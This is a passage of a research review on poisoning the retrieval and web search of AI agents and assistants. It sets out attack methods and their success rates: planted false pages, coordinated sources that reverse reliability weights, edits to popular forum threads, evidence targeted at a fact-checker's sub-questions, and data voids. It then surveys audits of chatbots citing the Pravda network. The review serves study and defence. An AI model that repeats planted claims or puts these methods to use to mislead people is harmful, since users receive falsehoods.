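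The tenant's alarm falls into the second group. A model that has never read about the Tarnbrook K2 can only compare the claim with what it knows about alarms in general, and ten years sounds reasonable. A plausibility check would stop a dealer who claimed that the alarm lasts ninety years, but attackers can choose plausible falsehoods.

Recent facts cause the opposite problem. If the manufacturer really did change the K2's life last month, an older model that remembers the previous figure might reject the correct one. Because checking against memory can reject real updates as well as planted ones, it works best on established facts, which a capable model has less need to look up.

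### Weighing sources by their record

A system can also give more weight to publishers that have been accurate before. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that estimates each source's accuracy without human fact-checkers:

1. It asks every source a set of test questions, answering each one from that source's documents alone.
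2. It takes a vote among the answers, at first giving all $N$ sources equal weight.
3. It calculates the share $w_i$ of source $i$'s answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. It gives the source a new weight, $v_i=Nw_i-1$, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

To answer a question, RA-RAG then works down the list from the most reliable source until it has four with relevant information, and takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 simulated sources, choosing four used 99.1% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than consulting all of them, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

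Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources, of which one to seven were adversaries. Adversaries gave true information 10% of the time, and the other sources did so 90% of the time. They report that RA-RAG held up well as the number of adversaries grew, while RobustRAG and ordinary RAG became much less accurate. The accuracy of a vote with equal weights fell sharply once more than four of the nine sources were adversaries.

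RA-RAG's weights still come from agreement, so a coordinated majority can reverse them. Suppose five of nine sources agree on a false answer to 90% of the test questions, and the other four are always right. The five win the first vote on every question, so each gets a weight of $9\times1-1=8$. The honest four match the winning answer only on the 10% of questions where the five are also right, so each gets a weight of $9\times0.1-1=-0.1$. An honest vote then counts slightly against its own answer. The method can withstand a majority of adversaries only if their false answers differ enough for the honest sources to win most votes.

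An attacker with fewer sources could instead build a good record. The dealer's review site might be accurate about every product except the K2 and score 99% on the test questions. RA-RAG would then give the site's one false claim more weight than a claim from an unknown site. Hwang and colleagues note the related risk that someone may hack a reliable account and publish falsehoods before its score changes.

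They also tested the estimates on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by an X account that shares breaking news. For one politician, the method estimated that 17.5% of 388 claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the X account, it estimated 66.0%, compared with a true share of 73.8%. It classified 79.5% of the individual posts correctly, compared with about 94% of the politicians' claims.

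The method did better on claims that journalists had already covered extensively. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because there are fewer references to check against. Google News probably also excludes many of the pages an attacker could easily create, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on an open search.

### The case for outside anchors

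A publisher's track record is an outside anchor only if someone establishes it without counting pages the attacker can write. For example, a company could have its staff check a sample of each publisher's claims against official records. This takes more work than RA-RAG's automatic vote, but the dealer can't improve his score by publishing pages that agree with one another.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the collusion result that a system needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as information about a publisher's authority, verified databases or cryptographic signatures. Li and colleagues recommend combining their filter with checks on where a document came from and whether its content is true. Neither group tested these measures against coordinated poisoning, so the main support for them is the argument that no rule can distinguish a perfect imitation from a real consensus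 if its only input is pages the attacker wrote.

The anchors also establish different things. A digital signature can show that a manual came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since, provided that the assistant got the manufacturer's key by a trustworthy route. It can't show that the manufacturer is right. An official register is stronger evidence for facts it determines itself, such as land ownership in some countries. A publisher's authority is weaker evidence, because reputable publishers make mistakes and sometimes copy them from one another. Hwang and colleagues add that reputation helps little with obscure sources and doesn't always match accuracy.

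The main limit is likely to be coverage, because many questions have no register or signed document that answers them. A list of trusted publishers may also include nobody who has written about the K2. The system then has to answer from weaker evidence or decline. An experiment on anchors would need to measure how often a suitable one exists, how often the system finds it, and how often an attacker can lead the system to a fake one.

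## Experiments with agents that search the web for themselves

Most of the systems described so far can't look for an outside anchor, because they receive one set of documents per question and have to answer from it. A search agent could look up the Tarnbrook K2's manual by name, open the manufacturer's site, or keep searching until it resolves a conflict between sources.

New queries may lead an agent away from the planted pages, but they may also bring in more of them. This is partly a matter of chance. Suppose each search has a 20% chance of returning a planted page, independently of the others. One search then finds a planted page 20% of the time, and ten searches find at least one $1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$ of the time. By then the agent has probably read more honest pages too, so it helps to keep two rates apart:

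$$\Pr(\text{repeats the claim})=\Pr(\text{retrieves it})\times\Pr(\text{repeats it}\mid\text{retrieves it})$$

Extra searching tends to raise the first rate. It helps only if it lowers the second by more.

The agent also bases its next query on what it has just read. If it has read the dealer's announcement that the K2 now lasts ten years, it may well search for that announcement, which will lead it back to the dealer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as a separate point of attack. Of the 34 studies it surveys, only about a quarter deal with how an agent plans its research.

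### One false article among many true ones

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites. GPT-5 generated the content, so the researchers knew which claims were true in each one. They also removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, so the agents could rely little on memory.

Each agent could run searches, open articles and use its tools for up to 100 rounds. In the attacked runs, Shah and Ozgur wrote one false article for the question and put it at the top of the results for the agent's first search.

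| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, one false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

Cross-checking should have worked here, because several articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually appeared in only one. People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This was a small sample from one of the four worlds, but it suggests that searchers could find enough evidence with this tool to answer correctly.

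Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models trust the top result too much, but they tested no other position, so this remains a guess. The questions may also have favoured the attacker, because no honest article contained a complete answer. An agent had to combine several articles to get one, whereas the false article may have offered a complete one. GPT-5 found combining articles difficult. It got a third of the questions wrong even without an attack, and in one run it made 162 tool calls and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

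### One search or several rounds

GPT-5 did far better in experiments by Dong and colleagues, who added one unreliable page to real Google results. They tested three designs. The simplest runs one search using the user's exact words. In the second, the model writes its own queries and can make up to three tool calls. The third, a deep-research design, breaks the question into parts and runs up to three rounds of two queries, reviewing its findings after each round.

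These are the attack success rates for misinformation, leaving out the other four risks they tested:

| Model | One search | Up to three tool calls | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9% | 81.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.7% | 81.7% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 37.4% |

The attack's average success rate against these four models fell from about 90% with one search to 62% with deep research. The choice of model mattered even more. With up to three tool calls, the attack succeeded 8.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 10.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 92.8% against GPT-4.1.

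It is unclear why one false page did so much more damage to GPT-5 in the artificial internets, but three differences between the experiments could each explain part of the gap. Dong and colleagues put their page at the end of the results, and they used real subjects that the model already knew something about. They also counted only answers that showed the intended harm, while Shah and Ozgur counted every wrong answer.

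Deep research probably helps less in practice than the table suggests. Dong and colleagues inserted the page only in the first search, so every later search diluted it with real results. A page on the actual web can reappear each time the agent searches the topic.

Dong and colleagues also tested two defences, both on the one-search design. A reminder that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. A filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove unreliable pages roughly halved attack success over all five risks, though it caught only 44% of those pages. The same model often followed such pages when its task was to answer the question, which is another case of a model detecting a problem without acting on it. Most of the pages the filter caught were fairly easy to spot because the researchers had not tried to disguise them, so a careful attacker would probably get more pages through.

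### How many pages, and when they arrive

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that one page was enough to mislead many of the agents they tested. They gave 100 research tasks to DeerFlow and WebThinker, two open-source systems that write long reports, and ran each system on three models from 2026. For every task, a language model wrote documents that supported one false conclusion. An attack counted as a success only if the finished report endorsed that conclusion.

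| Planted documents available | Reports that adopt the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

Adding more documents made little difference, as in the experiments on undefended document collections. These agents evidently accepted claims without waiting for a second source. Some of the false conclusions were also hard to contradict. One was that a chemistry program had gained a feature that doesn't exist, and few honest pages would include a denial of that. An agent that searches for conflicting evidence finds none, and can easily mistake this for confirmation.

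Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, responded more strongly to repetition. Its adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as a user's own files and left web search on. The product may treat such files differently from pages it finds online.

Luo and colleagues describe another attack, HAE-GEO, whose planted web pages back one another up. The invented corroboration made agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. Extra pages may therefore matter most against an agent that already doubts the first one.

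In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied when the documents appeared, using up to three per task. The false conclusion ended up in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they became available midway, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report.

The midway figure is hard to compare with the other two, because a midway document appeared only if it was relevant to one of the agent's queries. Comparing the start and end figures is fairer, because the agent was given the documents in both cases, with the late ones placed at the end of the last list of results. The 45-point difference between these figures is a rough estimate of how much protection an agent gets from the research it does after reading something false.

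WebThinker accounts for much of that protection. When the false documents came early, it adopted their conclusion in 27.7% of reports, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. When they came at the end, the rates were similar, at 87.7% and 83.3%. WebThinker breaks its task into smaller queries and condenses what it reads, so it has more opportunities to lose or replace an early falsehood.

An attacker can't control when an agent opens a page but may be able to influence it. Agents often start with broad searches and move on to specific ones, so a page written to match a specific query, such as one that checks whether the K2's life has changed, is more likely to turn up late.

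The documents' position in a list of results made almost no difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. This is evidence against the idea that agents mostly trust whatever ranks highest, although Shah and Ozgur tested different models on a different kind of question.

### Asking the agent to verify

Zhu and colleagues also tried two ways of making DeerFlow check its work. In the first, they instructed it to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or several independent, reliable sources supported it. In the second, another agent searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed the claims that failed.

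| Defence | Reports that adopt the false conclusion, range over three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both measures helped, in some cases a great deal, but the results depended heavily on the model. For one of the three models, using both measures was slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same poisoned collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

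The instruction has a similar weakness. It calls for independent sources that don't merely repeat one another, and three planted documents under the names of three institutions can appear to meet that requirement. Running the same test with a single planted document would show how much the attacker gains from planting several, but Zhu and colleagues tested the defences only with their standard setting of up to three.

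A document's publisher affected how often it misled the agents. They adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document carried the name of a prestigious institution and in 46.2% when it came from a source such as an enthusiasts' forum. For Gemini Deep Research, these figures were 54% and 8%. Format also had an effect. Research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports and social media posts in 37.5%.

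Favouring reputable publishers is sensible, but these agents judged reputation from details that an attacker can write. The dealer could present his claim as a technical bulletin from a fire-safety institute. The institute's name would offer no protection unless the assistant checked that the institute exists and that the bulletin is on its site.

An agent can also find the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. In two runs from *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of tests for deep-research agents, the agent retrieved evidence that explicitly refuted the false answer, then gave that answer anyway. In another, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence to settle the question.

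### Edits to pages that agents already read

An attacker who publishes a new page has to get it into the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attack called WARP, which avoids this problem by adding a short text to a page that agents already retrieve often, such as a popular Reddit thread.

The attack works because different questions on one topic keep leading an agent to the same few threads and videos, even if it phrases its queries differently each time. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask or how the agent will search.

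The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. Whenever an agent's search returned the page the researchers had chosen, their software added about 13 words to the short extract that the agent saw, leaving the real web unchanged. The added words recommended something that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. The researchers then counted how many reports named the made-up item.

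| Agent | Pages edited | Edited page retrieved | Fake named, if retrieved | Fake named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's main rates, 38% to 51% with one edited page and 42% to 62% with three, apply only to runs in which the agent retrieved an edited page. Across all reports, the fake appeared in 22% to 37% with one edited page and 33% to 46% with three.

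Editing more pages made the attack succeed more often. For STORM and OmniThink, this was mostly because the agents found an edited page more often. For Co-STORM, it was mostly because the agent named the fake more often once it had found an edited page.

STORM read the most widely, retrieving about 28 different pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. With one edited page, it also retrieved the planted text most often and named the fake in the largest share of reports. This is consistent with broader searching mainly giving an agent more chances to find the attacker's text, but it is only suggestive because the three agents differ in other ways.

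Planted text affected the agents' reports even when most of the text they retrieved was genuine. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the planted words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything they retrieved. With three edited pages, the fake appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which an agent had retrieved one of those pages.

An agent can catch a false figure for the alarm because the manual contradicts the dealer, but no guide to Austin mentions that Sol Azteca, the fake restaurant, doesn't exist. The agent would have to search for the restaurant by name and treat the lack of other results as a warning. This might work if the attacker had edited only one page, but if the attacker had edited three, the search could return the other two.

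Implausible claims seem to have been less likely to fool the agents. When the agents retrieved the edited page, they named a fake roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports and a fake cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Each topic had only a few runs per agent, so the exact figures mean little.

An agent that refuses to use Reddit, YouTube and six other sites with user-written content would not be affected by edits to those sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked these sites in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't measure what readers lose when reports leave out first-hand experience. That seems right for restaurants, but for questions about medicines or how long a safety device lasts, the loss is probably worth accepting. The attacker can still publish on a site that isn't blocked.

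Filtering out unnatural-sounding text would make the problem worse, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts and the filter would tend to remove the honest posts first.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Some automated fact-checkers break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. This can expose a lie that seems true until its details are checked. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant statements from supposed friends who confirm the letter. Those statements don't address where the story first appeared, so a fact-checker that also asks this will find a satirical website.

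He et al. tested two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, along with a simple one that searches for the whole claim at once. All three used GPT-4o-mini. The claims came from a collection of real fact-checks, each with its own set of about 820 web texts. An attack counted as successful if it reversed a verdict that the system had originally got right, for example from "supported" to "refuted".

The experiments compared generic planted evidence, made using the PoisonedRAG method, to planted evidence written for each of the smaller questions. In the table, 1% means roughly 8 planted texts per claim and 8% means roughly 66.

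| System | Generic, 1% | Targeted, 1% | Generic, 8% | Targeted, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim at once | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim lowered the success of generic evidence by 7 to 9 points at the lower dose and 12 to 15 at the higher one. It gave almost no protection against targeted evidence. At the lower dose, InFact did slightly worse than the system that doesn't split claims.

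Even generic evidence worked fairly often against the systems that split claims. In InFact, planted texts made up only 25% of what the system retrieved at the lower dose, compared with 69% in the simple system, yet more than a third of the attacks succeeded. In DEFAME, planted texts still made up 66% of what the system retrieved, but they apparently did less to answer the narrower questions.

Splitting does force the attacker to plan more. To defend the K2's ten-year figure, the dealer might need one page on when the figure changed, another on why, and a third on where the manufacturer announced it. A language model can write all three in seconds, so this adds little work if he can guess the questions.

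Fact-checkers often make the guessing easier by explaining their verdicts. He and colleagues had the attacker submit each claim beforehand, read the explanation, and devote more of the planted texts to the points that had mattered most. Without this allocation, the attack's success rate against InFact at the lower dose fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Hiding the explanations would make an attack harder, but it would also stop readers from checking the reasoning, which is a serious drawback for a fact-checker.

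A clustering filter like TrustRAG's reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. He et al. describe existing defences as ineffective, which seems too harsh for a filter that stopped about two fifths of the successful attacks. The two systems still reached some wrong verdict on about 47% of the claims, though. The filter worked better against generic evidence, reducing the attack's success rate to 10.0% and 13.9%, probably because targeted texts answer different questions and so resemble each other less.

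An attacker can also change which questions the agent asks. In an attack that Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, planted pages introduce an invented criterion for comparing products, and the agent then searches for products that meet it. Over 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Tagging information with its origin was a promising defence that didn't lower the quality of the reports, but an attacker could bypass it by spreading the planted content over several sites. Splitting the question into parts wouldn't help against this attack, since the attacker has supplied one of the parts.

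### True pages that answer a different question

*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can give a wrong answer even when its source is true. Asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, an agent found a true page about the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake, and gave that film as the winner. A perfect test for false statements would not prevent this error, although in principle it would stop all of the attacks described above, because they depend on a falsehood.

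The researchers took 100 questions from each of four standard test sets and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them so that the answers changed. They then added documents that correctly answered the rewritten questions and asked three agents the original questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of agent and test set. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for this kind of work.

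On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. The added documents appeared in its search results every time, but it opened one in 2 of 100 runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi. In another test set, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9 points, in some cases because the answer to the neighbouring question was a useful clue.

Repetition lowered accuracy even though every document was true. Tongyi got 49.5% of the original questions right when ten added records all answered the same neighbouring question, and 73.0% when the ten answered several different ones. An agent that takes repetition as a sign of truth can therefore be misled by accurate documents.

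In the tenant's case, suppose Tarnbrook also makes a K2 Plus, which really does last ten years. The dealer could publish several accurate pages about the K2 Plus and write them to match searches for the K2. An assistant that checks these pages against the manufacturer's site will find that they are correct, so the tenant still gets the wrong answer about the K2 even though the outside anchor works as intended.

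The assistant needs to check whether a page is about the right alarm as well as whether it is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested an instruction to keep track of the original question's conditions and state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. With GPT-5 mini, this lowered the share of runs that ended in the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, without reducing accuracy on clean questions. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so other errors must have replaced some of those avoided.

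### What the extra searching bought

Extra searching helped most in the experiments where the planted text could not come back.

| Comparison | Attack success | Could planted text return in later searches? |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then deep research (Dong and colleagues, four models) | 90% → 62% | No |
| Documents just before writing, then documents at the start (Zhu and colleagues) | 85.5% → 40.5% | Apparently not |
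| No check, then a second agent that checks the report (Zhu and colleagues) | 60–76% → 20–58% | Yes |
| Whole claim, then split claim, against targeted evidence at 8% (He and colleagues) | 65.7% → 60–64% | Yes |

The measures and models differ, so the sizes of these drops aren't directly comparable. The second agent is a partial exception to the pattern, since it helped some models a lot despite searching a poisoned collection. The two other designs provide less evidence about the value of searching, because the agents in the artificial internets hardly used the extra searches available to them, and the WARP experiments didn't vary how long an agent searched.

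For a developer, where an agent runs its second search therefore matters more than how many searches it runs, because a follow-up query to the same search engine gives the attacker another chance. Querying a source outside the attacker's control avoids this.

It is unclear how well the newest agents would do. In the experiments on artificial internets, unreliable pages, timing, user-written pages, fact-checkers and nearby questions, the models under attack date from mid-2026 or earlier, and many are much older. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in Dong and colleagues' tests is a good reason not to assume that later models share these weaknesses, at least against one bad page. There is much less reason to expect later models to do better against several pages that support one another, because a more careful agent will look for corroboration and find it on the attacker's other pages.

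None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded tested a full attack on a commercial product, from planting a page on the open web to the product's final answer. The main obstacle is ethical, since the planted page would also mislead real people. Companies could run such tests privately by inserting pages into their own search results. The most informative test would use a late-2026 agent and a topic with few genuine pages. Testers would plant several pages that make the same false claim and also answer the agent's likely follow-up searches, and would leave one official source that the agent can find.

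## Measurements of what deployed AI assistants cite

Audits of live assistants come closest to a test on commercial products. Researchers ask an assistant about subjects that a propaganda operation has covered, then count how many answers cite the operation's sites or repeat its claims. Audits are more realistic than the experiments on document collections because they test the assistant with its actual search engine, ranking and safeguards.

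An audit can't show whether an assistant gave an answer because several pages agreed. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same question with one planted page online and again with three, but they can't take other people's pages off the web. They also can't easily tell what an assistant read. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, describes Claude Sonnet 5 searching the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. A false claim may also come from the model's memory.

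### The Pravda network

The main real-world case of one operator publishing the same claims on many sites is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. The network's sites copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counts more than 3.7 million articles, about 394,000 of them aimed at France.

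The Pravda network's sites have very few human readers. The main English site averaged 955 visitors a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, therefore suspected that the sites were written for machines. It coined "LLM grooming" to describe mass-producing false stories so that language models will repeat them, either from training or from a search. Its researchers call this goal only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

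The Pravda network is cruder than the attacks in the experiments, where a language model wrote each planted text separately. A filter for near-duplicates should remove many of Pravda's copies, at least within one language, but it would miss places where other people have repeated the claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. An assistant that finds a claim on a Pravda site and again on Wikipedia may count one source as two.

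### Why audits of the same network disagree

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates than NewsGuard. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

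Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most can't be traced to the network through their citations. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds, and their counts give these rates:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
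| Three broad claims that the press has widely debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Five questions from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Five narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 13% |
| The last two groups, Copilot only | 80 | 28 | 35% |

One set of answers thus yields rates anywhere from 0% to 35%. Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine is a broad question, which thousands of reliable pages discuss. Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia is a narrow one. An audit's overall rate is an average over its questions, so it depends on how many of them are narrow.

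Other audits also found low rates. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions and got two citations of Pravda sites. NewsGuard itself found better results in an August 2026 test with the US broadcaster NPR. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots.

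None of these rates describes what ordinary users see, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask each kind of question. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate takes the rate from an audit, in which about 18% of answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and applies it to everyone's questions about Ukraine. But the auditors chose the questions, and some were deliberately slanted. The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate conservative because people probably ask more often than it assumed. That may be true, but the 18% could still be far too high for ordinary questions.

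### Russian-language answers about the Latvian election

The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The share of answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

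In September, before the full study came out, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, called deliberate poisoning the most likely explanation. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026) quotes him as saying a similar test in another country had not produced such results, so the cause seemed specific to Latvia.

The full study suggests otherwise. Citations of hostile-state sources did not rise before the election, as they might have if someone had been planting pages to influence it. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations came from the Pravda network. Most of the others led to openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. A comparison with Sweden's election found hostile-state sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers and in at most 0.6%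 of answers in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Asking in Russian therefore raises the rate in both countries. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute Latvia's higher figure to its Russian-language media, which Moscow has tried to influence for years.

The rate also differed widely between assistants. For Russian-language questions about Latvia, it was 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. Since all four draw on much the same public web, the companies' choices about search and ranking probably affect the rate a great deal.

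The answers were generally factual, and the larger problem was disclosure. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets, only 42 named the outlet in the text. A reader who sees three links under an answer cannot easily tell that two of them belong to the same government.

The wording of a question also mattered. When researchers asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which ran the audit behind the 18% figure, found a similar effect with questions biased in Russia's favour. ISD's *Talking Points* also reports that questions about peace talks drew twice as many such citations as questions about refugees, while the language of the question made little difference. ISD tested English, Spanish,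 French, German and Italian, but not Russian, so its finding about language is compatible with the results from Latvia.

### Audits aimed at false claims

Two audits from 2026 deliberately used questions likely to expose problems. For its brief, GDI built questions around data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. It collected 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims.

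| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeat the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, answers that present it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, answers that flag or contradict it | 60% | 20% |

The 70% figure is a poor measure of how often assistants mislead people, because GDI deliberately chose difficult topics and counted answers that repeated a claim only to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in 34%. These figures are more useful, but they still apply only to data voids.

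The other audit tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from ten of its articles and put questions about them to five models in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, gives the results:

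- 16.6% of answers served the group's aims, either by endorsing its claims or by treating them as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions.
- 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

OpenAI objected that the study used a version of GPT that had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral said the study used a raw model rather than its finished product. The results are therefore weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

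The Demos study is closer to coordinated poisoning than the Latvian one. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that the 3,000 answers cited the group's material through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced one another. Miller calls this "synthetic laundering", making one source look like many. However, the published figures don't show whether answers got worse when an assistant found more of those sites, so they can't establish that corroboration was to blame.

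### Deliberate planting, data voids or choice of sources

Miller sees the Demos results as evidence of deliberate targeting, partly because 98% of the group's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* replies that a common website plugin adds this setting automatically. The setting does appear in the code of Euronews' article about the study, so it is poor evidence of intent. The post also objects that Demos did not separate what the models retrieved from what they had learned in training.

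There is better evidence that somebody wants to influence AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents about a Russian plan to shape what these systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. But the existence of a plan doesn't show that it worked, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

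Alyukov and colleagues favour data voids as the explanation. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they found none in answers to broad ones. They add that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, so it doesn't seem to target subjects that lack coverage.

The argument is convincing against the idea that Pravda has corrupted the models' training in general, but less convincing against the idea that it has planted pages in search results. Planted pages compete only with other pages on the same topic, so even a successful attack would show up mainly on narrow questions. The two explanations also overlap, because an attacker can create a data void by inventing an event. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of NewsGuard's 33% figure, describes propaganda as exploiting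 gaps in online information.

In the Latvian results, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had good alternatives, and the sources were mostly open about who ran them, so neither explanation fits well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the main cause was how assistants select sources. The most reasonable reading is that narrow, invented claims get into answers because no other coverage competes with them, while Russian state media get into answers on broad topics because assistants don't rank them low enough. Additional honest coverage would help with the invented claims but would do little about the ranking.

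### Why a data void defeats cross-checking

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry announced that it had, and state media repeated the announcement. According to GDI, Russia never took the village, so the mainstream press had no reason to write about it. An assistant that searches for a second or third source finds more outlets quoting the ministry.

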